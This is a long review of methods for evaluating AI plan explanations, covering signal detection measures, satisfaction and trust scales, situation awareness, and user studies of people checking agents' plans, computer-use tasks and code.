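Researchers who plant an error know the right answer and can show everyone the same fault. But they also choose how hard it is to find, and they may choose faults that the agent would never produce. Ghosh and colleagues told a language model which kind of error to write into each plan and tried to keep the errors plausible. The 15 participants in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) looked for five planted faults copied from ones that programmers had reported. Copying reported faults makes the test more realistic, and the researchers still know the right answers.

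Naturally occurring errors are realistic by definition, but nobody has a full list of them. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), five developers and designers of a game-playing agent examined its reasoning in games it lost. They found, for example, that the agent predicted its bases would have more health at one decision point than at the previous one, which the game doesn't allow. Such findings were useful to the developers, but they can't be turned into a detection rate because nobody knows how many flaws the reviewers missed. Examining only lost games also leaves out any flaws in the agent's reasoning in games it won.

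*Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) combined the two approaches. Researchers planted abnormal decisions in an agent's behavior, but participants could also report others, and reviewers judged whether those were abnormal. Such judgements can be difficult, because what counts as an error can depend on who defines the task. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant who had asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site noticed that the agent had returned only five of the six, but thought this was probably good enough.

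### Why some of the plans must be sound

The *RLExplorer* participants knew from the start that the program had many faults, so they never had to decide whether anything was wrong. If a test asks people to accept or reject each plan and every plan is faulty, a person who rejects everything gets full marks. Adding sound plans exposes this strategy, because the person will wrongly reject those too. The hit rate is the share of faulty plans a person rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound plans they reject.

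Suppose two people each check ten faulty and ten sound plans for the delivery robot.

| | Faulty plans flagged | Sound plans flagged | Right answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 14 of 20 | 1.1 |
| Person B | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 14 of 20 | 1.3 |

Going by the hit rate, A looks much better. In total right answers they are equal. The measure in the last column, called d′ ("d-prime"), puts B slightly ahead:

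d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The measure d′ comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each plan arouses some suspicion and that a person flags every plan above a personal threshold. Suspicion follows one bell curve for sound plans and another for faulty plans, which overlap, though faulty plans arouse more suspicion on average. d′ is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. It is 0 for someone who flags sound and faulty plans equally often, however many they flag. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes 0.84 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. d′ is z for the proportion of faulty plans flagged minus z for the proportion of sound plans flagged. For A, this is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. For B, it is 0 − (−1.28), or about 1.3.

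A separate measure, c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], gives the threshold. It is negative for people who flag readily and positive for people who hesitate. Here A scores −0.3 and B scores 0.6. An explanation that makes people more suspicious of every plan would lower c and raise the hit rate, but it might not change d′. If a study reported only hits, this would look like better understanding.

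The person with the higher d′ isn't necessarily the better supervisor. A missed two faults and raised four false alarms, while B missed five and raised one. If overlooking a stranded robot does more harm than rechecking a good plan, A's errors do less harm overall on this set of plans. The proportion of faulty plans also matters. With 10 faulty plans among 200, and the same rates, A would flag 8 faulty plans and 76 sound ones, while B would flag 5 and 19. Colleagues might soon stop listening to A because of the false alarms.

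Twenty plans are also too few to separate these two people. If B had flagged one more sound plan, B's d′ would have fallen to 0.8, below A's. If B had flagged none, d′ would have had no finite value, because z of 0 is minus infinity. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each type, before calculating the rates. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), in which people tried to tell AI from humans, gives this remedy.

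The same terms can have opposite meanings in related research. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines a hit as accepting correct advice and a false alarm as accepting incorrect advice, so a missed error counts as a false alarm there. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* gives the share of people's reports that were wrong, which differs from the false-alarm rate. In the example above, 4 of A's 12 flags were wrong, or 33 per cent, but A's false-alarm rate was 40 per cent.

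Ghosh and colleagues scored both kinds of mistake. They compared four groups, some of which had to answer questions about the plan before giving a final verdict. The group that was asked what the AI had assumed accepted the fewest faulty plans, and the group that was asked what would happen if a step changed accepted the most (p = .008 for the difference). But a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, ranked the groups' accuracy in exactly the reverse order. It also reversed the finding that people did worse on the faulty plans. This could mean that one analysis counted right answers as wrong, and the comparison isn't safe to rely on until someone explains the reversal.

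### Judging a robot's route from an outdated map

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested explanations by asking people to check plans. Twenty-seven people each played a commander outside a building who received routes from a robot inside. The commander's floor map differed from the robot's, so a sensible route could look wrong. Participants could ask for an explanation, which revealed details missing from their map, and then call the route optimal or suboptimal, or pass. Each person worked through 12 maps.

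The paper covers three kinds of explanation. One lists every difference between the two maps, another focuses on differences that affect the plan's steps, and the third gives the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal on the commander's map. With all three, the person still has to work out what the corrections mean for the route, so this is a fair test of whether people can use an explanation.

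People gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each explanation. The difference between right and wrong was 70 points, so an explanation improved the expected score if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than about 7 percentage points. The penalty for wrong answers would not have discouraged guessing much, since guessing at random between optimal and suboptimal still earns 15 points on average. People were also told they could lose 400 points, which gave them a reason to take the possibility of an invalid plan seriously.

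All 12 plans were valid, however, so a person who called every one valid would have been right every time. The study therefore has a false-alarm rate for validity but no hit rate, and it cannot show whether the explanations would have helped anyone catch a route the robot could not follow.

Sreedharan and colleagues later summarized the result as showing that most participants correctly identified whether plans were valid and optimal. The original paper charts accuracy without giving percentages in the text, and only for participants who chose to ask for explanations. It gives no comparable figure for people who judged the same plans without explanations. The result suggests that people can use map corrections to assess a route, but it does not show how much the corrections improved their judgement.

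### Checking a computer-use agent

The three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used errors that the agent made on its own. Each involved 12 employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two. In the first study, people supervised the agent while it worked and could step in. Even so, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 at collecting recipes and 10 of 12 at pricing the aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart held only two.

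In the second study, people returned to finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They saw one of three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, or a checklist of requirements and assumptions. They caught 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 with the linked text and 15 with the checklist. They accepted nearly all the correct answers under all three. But each summary was paired with a different set of tasks, so the checklist's tasks may have been easier.

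People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's approach was reasonable, and they may well have been right. The agent could follow a sensible plan and still misread a web page, and a summary of the plan would not show that mistake. An error-finding study has to separate faults in the plan from faults in carrying it out, because people who understand the plan perfectly can still miss a badly executed step.

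For the third study, the team added the checklist to the agent's full record and linked each requirement to the evidence. Twelve new participants checked four answers with this interface and four with the old one. Half of the answers in each set of four were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77.1 per cent with the new interface and 72.9 per cent with the old one.

In the published figures, each interface produced 48 judgements, 24 of them on wrong answers, and people caught 13 of those 24 with either one. The entire difference in accuracy comes from the correct answers, of which people wrongly rejected two with the old interface and none with the new one. If we pool everyone's judgements and apply the correction for zero counts, d′ rises from 1.4 with the old interface to 2.2 with the new one. Two judgements are enough to produce this large rise, which shows how unstable d′ is when people judge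 few correct answers.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report their results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = (new average − old average) / standard deviation × correction

When people caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The difference of −41 seconds, divided by a standard deviation of about 62 and multiplied by a correction of 0.97, gives an effect size of −0.65. The correction is slightly below 1 because small samples tend to exaggerate such differences. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

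| Outcome | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people caught an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy over all answers | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are wide. For time, the interval runs from a very large saving to a slight loss, and the estimate shrinks to −0.29 when all answers are included. For accuracy, it runs from a medium-sized harm to a large improvement, so there is no clear effect, but one can't be ruled out. Only the interval for confidence excludes zero, and barely. The intervals for time and confidence may be too narrow, because the calculation treats several judgements by the same person as independent. A study of twelve people can reveal how an interface misleads someone, but it is too small to measure a modest effect.

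With the new interface, however, people who accepted an answer were about as confident when it was wrong as when it was correct. They rated their confidence at 4.82 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.71 for correct ones, compared with 3.64 and 5.05 with the old interface. One possible cause is that the checklist showed a green check mark for any requirement the agent recorded as met, even when the agent was wrong.

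Many participants also redid the task in the browser. This is a good way to check an answer, but it doesn't require understanding what the agent did, and it may have made the results for the two interfaces more similar.

### Silent defects in a coding agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to accept a coding agent's work or find what was wrong with it. People who supervise an agent's plan do the same, though this study tested code. Each person completed six short Python tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible failure, meaning that automatic checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

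People could not move on until the checks passed, so only the silent defects tested whether they could notice errors unaided. They fixed these in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 per cent. The rate for individual defects ranged from 1 in 12 to 9 in 12, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. An error-finding score reflects knowledge of the subject as well as understanding of the agent's work, so groups that receive different explanations need to be equally skilled.

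Dissanayake and colleagues divide oversight into three parts. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people rate themselves as having checked. Behavioral oversight is what they visibly did, such as rereading the requirements or running their own tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the planted defect. This last measure does not count unnecessary changes to correct code, so it gives a hit rate but no false-alarm rate.

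Whether people checked the agent's work was a poor guide to whether they fixed the defect. They did some checking beyond what the study required in 65 of the 71 cases, but examined a risk specific to the task in only 40. In 35 of those 40, they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of the 35 they didn't see that the output on the screen was wrong. They recognized what the evidence meant in the other 30 and fixed the defect in 26 of those. They fixed two more defects by other routes. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

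Confidence was also a poor guide to whether people had fixed a defect. People rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix, and average confidence was only slightly higher for the defects they fixed. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 for fixed defects and 3.49 for the rest. These ratings were useful mainly within individuals. A person who felt more thorough than usual generally had been, but someone who always gave high ratings was not necessarily more careful than anyone else.

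The test also changed how people behaved. After three tasks they saw how well their solutions had worked, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first half to 51 per cent in the second. They did extra checking about as often as before, but chose better checks and interpreted the results better. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap in the questions. Four of the six tasks contained a defect, a rate high enough to make people suspicious.

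Task order may also have mattered. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence at most. If the effect is real, a series of sound plans could lower someone's score on the next faulty one, and researchers would need to vary the order before attributing a difference in scores to the explanations.

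## What do questionnaires measure, and which batteries combine them with tests?

The quickest way to evaluate a plan explanation is to ask its readers, for example by having them rate the delivery robot's reason for recharging from 1 to 5. This doesn't require a new situation, a planted error or an answer key. But people can like an explanation without learning much from it, so several groups have proposed metric batteries, which are sets of measures to use together.

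### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Most research teams write their own questions. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* reviewed 73 papers with user studies and found that only 19 shared an evaluation framework with another paper in the sample. Four used the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues published in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). They define satisfaction as how well people feel they understand the system. People rate eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

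| Statement, in paraphrase | What it records |
|---|---|
| The explanation has made clear to me how the tool works. | Perceived understanding |
| I find the explanation satisfying. | Feeling |
| It goes into enough detail. | Opinion of the content |
| Nothing seems to be missing. | Opinion of the content |
| It tells me how to use the tool. | Usefulness |
| It helps me with what I want to do. | Usefulness |
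| It shows me how accurate the tool is. | Perceived knowledge of the tool's accuracy |
| It helps me decide when to trust the tool and when not to. | Perceived ability to judge the tool |

Only the first statement is directly about understanding how the tool works. Someone who rates it 2 and everything else 5 averages 4.6, which looks like a great success. Some of the other statements are hard for a user to judge. For example, a person who reads the robot's sentence about recharging can't tell whether it leaves out something important about the planner unless they already know the planner.

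Hoffman and colleagues took the main qualities of a good explanation from earlier research and turned them into nine statements. They then asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers, organized by the US defense research agency DARPA, whether each statement was essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. They summarized the answers as a content validity ratio:

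content validity ratio = 2 × (share who chose "essential" or "useful") − 1

The ratio is 0 if half of the raters approve of a statement and 1 if all of them do. It averaged 0.60 among computer scientists and 0.43 among people with doctorates. Hoffman and colleagues cite 0.50 as the threshold but still describe the agreement as reasonably high. The usual version of the ratio counts only ratings of "essential", so the threshold is easier to reach with their version. They dropped one statement about irrelevant details because many raters found it confusing.

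The wording also changed after the raters had seen it. The first statement was about understanding the explanation in the draft, but in the published scale it is about understanding the tool from the explanation, which is a stronger claim. A study of plans would have to change the wording again, because "how the tool works" refers to the planner rather than to a particular plan.

### Reliability and validity

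A scale is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what researchers say it measures. Suppose people judge the robot's explanations entirely by how friendly they sound. Their answers to all eight statements might agree closely and be the same a week later, so the scale would be reliable, but it would not be a valid measure of understanding.

Researchers usually report one kind of reliability, internal consistency, which is how closely the answers to different statements go together. The standard measure is Cronbach's alpha. If k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between them, then its standardized form is:

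alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Alpha rises with the number of statements. With an average correlation of 0.43 between statements, three statements give an alpha of 0.69 and eight give 0.86. Alpha also rises when several statements mean nearly the same thing, so a very high alpha can be a sign of repetition.

Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 for the satisfaction scale but don't say whose answers they used. They also report an average correlation of 0.71 between the statements, which would give an alpha of about 0.95, so one of the figures is probably wrong. Later evidence suggests the scale is internally consistent. For example, *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data* reports an alpha of 0.91.

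The evidence for validity is thinner. Hoffman and colleagues had eight students and junior researchers at one of their own institutes rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant or false statements. Good explanations averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00. However, the published scale has eight statements, each rated on five points, so 42.75 is above the maximum possible total of 40. The reported F statistic of 0.455, which compares the difference between the explanations with the variation in the ratings, is also inconsistent with the reported significance level of about .08. A value of 4.55 would fit, so the decimal point may be misplaced.

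Even with correct figures, the result would show only that people give higher ratings to much better written explanations. Nobody took a test of understanding, so the result could not show whether people who give higher ratings understand more.

Hoffman and colleagues call this a test of discriminant validity, though the term more often means that a scale can be distinguished from scales that measure other things. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) checked whether this held for a different set of questions, in a study where 166 people compared two kinds of explanation from a system that detects fake reviews. Ratings of satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99. The study kept them as separate measures because earlier research treats them as different ideas, but with these data either rating could have replaced the other. The likely cause is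 a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every rating. If the same happens with plan explanations, a separate question about understanding adds little to a question about satisfaction.

Ratings may also depend more on the latest explanation than on how well people understand the system. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, 80 people followed medical cases diagnosed by an AI. People who received explanations of particular diagnoses were more satisfied than a group with no explanations, but people who received only a general explanation of the AI were not. The study concludes that people focus on the immediate situation when they rate their satisfaction, but the general explanation may instead have taught them little. For the robot, the study's conclusion would mean that satisfaction ratings reflect whether people liked the reason for today's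 route more than whether they understand the planner.

### Stated trust and reliance

Trust questionnaires have a similar problem. They also measure an attitude people report rather than reliance, which is behavior such as accepting the robot's route without checking it. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) calls the attitude perceived trust and the behavior demonstrated trust, and notes that perceived trust has received more attention.

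People's trust in an agent can easily differ from their reliance on it. A dispatcher may accept a route from a robot they distrust because there is no time to check it, or check every route from a robot they trust because the rules require it. Researchers can measure reliance by how often people change their own answer after seeing the agent's recommendation. More reliance isn't always better, so researchers need to count these changes separately for sound and faulty plans here too.

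Hoffman and colleagues also recommend an eight-statement trust scale. The statements cover whether people are confident in the tool, find it predictable, reliable and fast, feel safe relying on it, are wary of it, think it does better than a novice, and like using it. The reliability statement includes being able to count on the tool to be correct all the time. Nobody should agree with that if the agent sometimes makes mistakes, so a perfect score can be a sign of too much trust.

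They took most of the new scale's statements from older scales, and inferred from the overlap that it was reliable and had suitable content. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues tested the new scale directly in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024). Each of 1,485 people watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI worked well in one video and failed badly in the other, for example by telling the user that the sky is brown or by apparently not slowing down for a pedestrian.

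The researchers used factor analysis, which checks whether a few underlying attitudes could explain the pattern of answers. A single attitude fitted Hoffman's trust scale fairly well. One index of fit, which should be at least 0.95, was 0.986, and alpha was 0.95. But the analysis pooled ratings of very good and very bad systems. In such data, agreement with almost any set of favorable statements will rise and fall together, so the result doesn't establish that the single attitude is trust rather than general approval.

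A model with a single attitude fitted an older and more widely used scale, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, much less well, with a fit index of 0.887. This scale has seven statements about trust and five about distrust. A model that treated trust and distrust as separate attitudes fitted the data better, and Scharowski and colleagues advise against combining them into one score. They acknowledge that the wording could have caused the split, since all the distrust statements are negative.

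McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors in Jian's scale but used a single average. In their first study, 270 people read a short story about a self-driving car, a shopping assistant or a medical app that had worked well or badly. Trust was 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher when the system had worked well. Background variables and the quality of the system explained 35 to 64 per cent of the variation in how much people intended to use it, and adding their trust scores raised this to 73 to 88 per cent.

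These figures are impressive, but people stated their intentions on a similar seven-point scale shortly after rating their trust, so anyone who tends to choose high numbers would do so on both. Neither study let people use a system, so neither shows that trust scores predict reliance. Both studies also compared systems that plainly differed in quality. Studies of plan explanations usually keep the agent the same and change only the explanation, which may make a much smaller difference.

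### What self-report is good for

Questionnaires can still be useful, partly because they are cheap. Scharowski and colleagues collected 2,970 sets of answers by paying people £1.50 each for about 11 minutes, whereas the studies of people checking a web-browsing agent had 12 participants each. But a large sample helps only if the questions measure something relevant.

Researchers also want to know about people's opinions and experiences. Two explanations of the robot's route might lead to the same test scores even if one takes much more effort to follow. People can report that effort and say which explanation they prefer. *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* (Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues, 2023) describes attempts to infer opinions from facial expressions instead. This method avoids repeated questions, but it needs complicated equipment,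 and expressions are harder to interpret than an answer to a direct question.

Opinions may also affect whether people adopt a system. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that how easily people can be persuaded to adopt a system may be the most powerful test of its performance. They cite early medical programs, whose developers added explanations because doctors wouldn't trust the programs without them. But they think many users will adopt a system with shallow explanations, so adoption isn't good evidence of understanding.

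The scales in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, by Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, measure how transparent people find a technology and also how much transparency they need. Someone who gives the robot's explanation for recharging a low rating may simply not care why it recharges.

### Hoffman's battery and its causal chain

Hoffman and colleagues meant the satisfaction and trust scales to be used alongside other measures. They propose six kinds of measure, linked by a hypothesis. Good explanations that satisfy people should improve their mental models, and better mental models should lead to appropriate trust and better performance. The journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), covers the same six kinds.

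**Explanation goodness** is measured with a checklist of seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the explanation is detailed enough. Researchers or other experts fill it in, and they should not be the people who built the system. The **satisfaction** scale has almost the same questions, but users answer them after using the system for a task, which the experts have not done.

**Curiosity** is measured with a list of six possible reasons for requesting an explanation, such as wanting to know what the agent will do next or why it didn't do something else. A dispatcher who ticks the second reason probably wants to know why the robot didn't go to the laboratory first, which a list of its steps would not explain. Hoffman and colleagues include curiosity because an explanation can discourage questions, for example by overwhelming people with detail, and leave a wrong mental model in place.

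For **mental models**, they list eleven methods that researchers can choose from. The table applies them to the delivery robot.

| Method | What a dispatcher would do | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Talk while working out a route for the robot | Transcripts take a long time to analyze |
| Thinking aloud with questions | Do the same while a researcher asks questions | Depends on the researcher's skill |
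| Looking back | Describe their reasoning afterwards, perhaps over a video | People can overestimate their understanding |
| Structured interview | Answer prepared questions about how the robot plans | Depends on the researcher's skill |
| Card sorting | Group terms such as "battery" and "charger" by similarity | Reveals little about processes |
| Nearest neighbor | Pick the diagram closest to what they believe | People can overestimate their understanding |
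| Self-explanation | Explain the robot's planning in their own words | Explaining can itself improve understanding |
| Glitch detector | Find what is wrong in an explanation of the robot | Researchers have to build in the faults |
| Prediction | Say what the robot will do, and why | Researchers have to justify their choice of cases |
| Diagramming | Draw how the battery, parcels and route are connected | Takes time |
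| ShadowBox | List an explanation's strengths and weaknesses, then compare with an expert's list | May miss much of the mental model |

The glitch detector is an error-finding task, but the error is in an explanation, not in the agent's plan. Someone could find a false sentence about the planner and still overlook a recharge missing from the plan.

Many of these methods produce sentences or diagrams, which researchers then have to score. Hoffman and colleagues suggest breaking an expert's explanation into separate claims and counting how many of them the user also makes. If the expert makes five claims about the robot's route and a dispatcher makes three of them, the dispatcher scores 60 per cent. Falsely claiming that the robot recharges after every parcel wouldn't lower the dispatcher's score. The score measures how complete the mental model is, so researchers would need to count false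 claims separately.

They recommend using more than one method and say 10 to 12 representative participants are enough for this part of a study. If those participants' mental models match their performance, later studies could measure performance alone.

**Trust** should be measured several times, because it changes as people see the agent succeed and fail. **Performance** includes how well people predict the agent, how well they and the agent do the task together, and how easily they can correct it.

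Because the battery measures each stage separately, researchers can check whether each stage leads to the next. If an explanation raised satisfaction but left predictions unchanged, it would have failed to improve people's mental models, and a study that used only the satisfaction scale could not detect this. People can also perform well without a good mental model. Hoffman and colleagues cite a simulated factory in which operators could control the process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it.

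The battery doesn't specify what score is good enough. Hoffman and colleagues draw a comparison with surgery, where a 90 per cent success rate might be poor for one operation and miraculous for another. A hospital that uses robots to deliver medicine would likewise need a higher standard than an office that uses them to deliver parcels.

### Relying on observable behavior

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers often use only the questionnaires from Hoffman's battery, and use them badly. They say researchers adopt the scales without a proper basis in survey design, which can bias the results. Answers may also depend on who takes part and how the questions are phrased. Researchers then call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing whether it served its purpose for the people it was meant for.

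This is mainly a criticism of how people use the battery, which itself includes prediction tasks and performance measures. Gyevnar and Towers would make such measures central. They want to know whether an explanation is actionable, meaning it can affect what people do. That definition is too broad on its own, since a misleading explanation can also affect what people do. Most of their measures avoid this problem because they have right answers or count successes.

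They divide their measures by purpose. "Debugging" covers checking an agent before people use it and investigating faults afterwards, and uses the prediction and counterfactual questions already described. "Teaming" covers people who supervise an agent, get help from it or work alongside it. Here researchers can measure how much the team achieves, how often its members get in each other's way, and how long the work takes. For example, a colleague might get in the delivery robot's way by setting out to collect a parcel that the robot is already fetching.

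| Measure | Drawbacks that Gyevnar and Towers admit |
|---|---|
| Next action | Can be easy to guess, and reveals little about long tasks |
| Goal | Researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | There is no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Change that would alter the action | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computing |
| Team's achievement | A team can do well without any explanation |
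| Conflicts within the team | Hard to measure |
| Time taken | Varies a lot for other reasons, and fast work isn't necessarily good work |

Avoiding answer leakage also restricts what an explanation can contain. If the test asks about the agent's next action or what would change that action, the explanation can't include this information, even when it would be the most useful thing to know. Researchers may therefore test a less helpful explanation than the one they would give to users.

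None of the debugging measures requires people to find a bug, so a study of debugging would also need an error-finding task.

Gyevnar and Towers also recommend a comparison group that gets no explanation, which would help account for teams that do well without one. They illustrate the measures with the soldier and villager in their grid world but report no study with participants. They explain what each measure would capture but don't show that one predicts success in real work better than another.

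### Questions during the task

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them, and researchers have long studied it in people who operate complex machines. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) gives Mica Endsley's standard definition, which has three levels: noticing what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next.

Sanneman and Shah apply this to explanations in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (2022). They use the information people need at each level to design and assess explanations. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) adapts the framework to self-driving cars and describes the levels as what the AI decided, why, and what it will decide in a similar situation later. The delivery robot's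 dispatcher might have to say where the robot is heading, why it is going to the charger first, and what it will do tomorrow if the battery is equally low.

The usual test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) describes how researchers stop a simulation at a random moment, blank the screen and ask factual questions. This checks what people know during the task, so they don't have to remember it until the end. Questions about the first two levels of situation awareness also help to locate a misunderstanding, because someone who predicts the robot's next move wrongly may have misread the battery display or may not know why the battery matters.

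The interruptions are intrusive and may change what people pay attention to, because anyone asked about the battery will probably watch it from then on. Researchers can avoid disrupting real work by using recordings. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, 100 people watched recorded drives on public roads in Las Vegas and answered questions when the replay froze. Because they were only watching, their answers may not show what they would have noticed while supervising a car.

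Sanneman and Shah's framework also covers workload and trust. Workload matters when deciding how much and how often to explain, since busy people may be unable to use another explanation, even a good one.

### Measures for robots

Wachowiak and colleagues note that many questionnaires come from research on programs that classify medical images or decide on loans. A robot, by contrast, has to fit its explanation into what people are doing, and it can point at things or flash a light. Hoffman's trust scale needs rewording for robots, which can change what it measures. The timing of a trust questionnaire also matters. Wachowiak and colleagues cite a literature review that found people often start with low trust in robots and gain it with experience, while trust in AI without a body often starts high and falls.

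Their survey sorts measures by whether they concern an explanation's content, effects, faithfulness or timing. The measures of content include users' ratings. One questionnaire, by Silva and colleagues, has 30 questions on whether people could apply the explanations to new cases, whether they understand the agent's reasons and whether the explanations are useful. In a study of 286 people, the answers correlated with measures of trust and performance. Hoffman's original checks of the satisfaction scale lacked this sort of evidence. However, Silva's questions about applying explanations to new cases still record what people think they could do.

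Measures of content can also be based on conflicting ideas of what makes a good explanation. Some formulas penalize an explanation for every extra rule, on the assumption that simpler is better. But Zemla and colleagues found that people preferred complex explanations that mention several causes. Wachowiak and colleagues conclude that the right amount of detail depends on the situation.

An explanation is faithful if it gives the real reasons for what the agent did. Neither ratings nor team performance can establish this, because people may like and benefit from a false explanation. Faithfulness is easier to achieve with planners, because an explanation can use the same facts and costs that the planner used. Deciding how much to leave out is often harder. For example, the robot's sentence about recharging is true, but it omits the lengths of the corridors.

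An explanation can also be true and clear but come at the wrong time. Wachowiak and colleagues describe an earlier study of when to give explanations, in which people played a cooking game with an agent. Players rewatched their games and described their thoughts, and two researchers then marked when the players had been confused or the agent had made mistakes. Explanations would probably have helped at those moments.

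They recommend that researchers use several methods and state exactly what each one evaluates. For example, researchers should report that an explanation improved performance or satisfaction, not just that it was good. The table compares what their survey and the three batteries include.

| Source | Understanding | Opinion, trust and effort | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | Eleven methods, including prediction, diagrams and finding faults in an explanation | Satisfaction and trust scales, curiosity checklist | Experts' checklist, performance of the person and the team |
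| Gyevnar and Towers | Prediction of actions, sub-goals and goals, and of changes that would alter an action | Self-report as a supplement, time as a rough sign of effort | Team's achievement, speed and conflicts |
| Sanneman and Shah | Questions about what the agent decided, why, and what comes next | Measures of trust and workload | Guidance on how much to explain and how often |
| Wachowiak and colleagues | Prediction tasks and questions during the interaction | Questionnaires, interviews and thinking aloud | Faithfulness, timing, reliance and team performance |

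## Which measures have studies of plan explanations used, and what did they find?

Most studies of plan explanations have used only one or two measures, and that choice largely determined what they could show. For example, scoring the plans that people end up with can show whether an explanation helped them, but not necessarily whether they understood the agent's plan.

### Ratings on their own

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, built a system that answers questions of the form "Why A rather than B?" Someone might ask the delivery robot why it drives on from the laboratory to the desk rather than going back the way it came. The system adds the person's alternative to the problem as a constraint, runs the planner again and shows the new plan next to the old one. In this example, the new plan would use 22 units of charge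 instead of 16. The person can then ask further questions, each of which adds another constraint.

An earlier study in the same paper supports this choice of format. In it, 15 people saw plans for three tasks and asked 168 questions about them. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and 151 fitted one of seven contrastive types. The most common type, with 75 questions, was why a particular action was in the plan at all.

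In an evaluation of the system, 20 volunteers imagined working in a warehouse where robots move pallets between shelves. They could question the plan until they were satisfied that they understood it or no longer found the system useful. Ten saw the old and new plans with the differences colored in and the costs highlighted, and the other ten saw the same pairs without the highlighting. Everyone then filled in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. The median answer was 4 ("somewhat agree") with highlighting and 3 ("neutral") without it.

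Krarup and colleagues present the scale as a way to evaluate how well participants understood the plans, but nobody had to predict an action, find a fault or answer a factual question about the plan. They also say that they did not try to track how people's models changed. They found that people were more satisfied with a comparison when the software pointed out the differences. Both groups received the alternative plans, so the study can't show whether providing those plans was better than giving no explanation.

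The statistical evidence is also weaker than the reported p value of about one in ten million suggests. That value is consistent with a test that treated all 160 ratings (20 people times eight statements) as independent, but one person's eight answers tend to be correlated.

The group with highlighting asked more questions (5.1 on average, against 3.7) and spent about three minutes longer with the system. They may have been more interested, or the highlighting may have raised new questions. In their written comments, one person reported having no problem understanding the plan thanks to the system, while others wanted to know the rules behind the plan or the logic behind each action. A few prediction questions would have shown whether the first person did understand the plan.

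### Questions about the explanation

In *VizXP*, Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2021) tested people on a task that involved getting a package from one city to another by truck and airplane. As in the study of robot routes and outdated maps, they deliberately misinformed participants about the task and then corrected the error. Some participants had instructions that left out the rule that airplanes can fly only between hubs. Others had the wrong starting location for the package.

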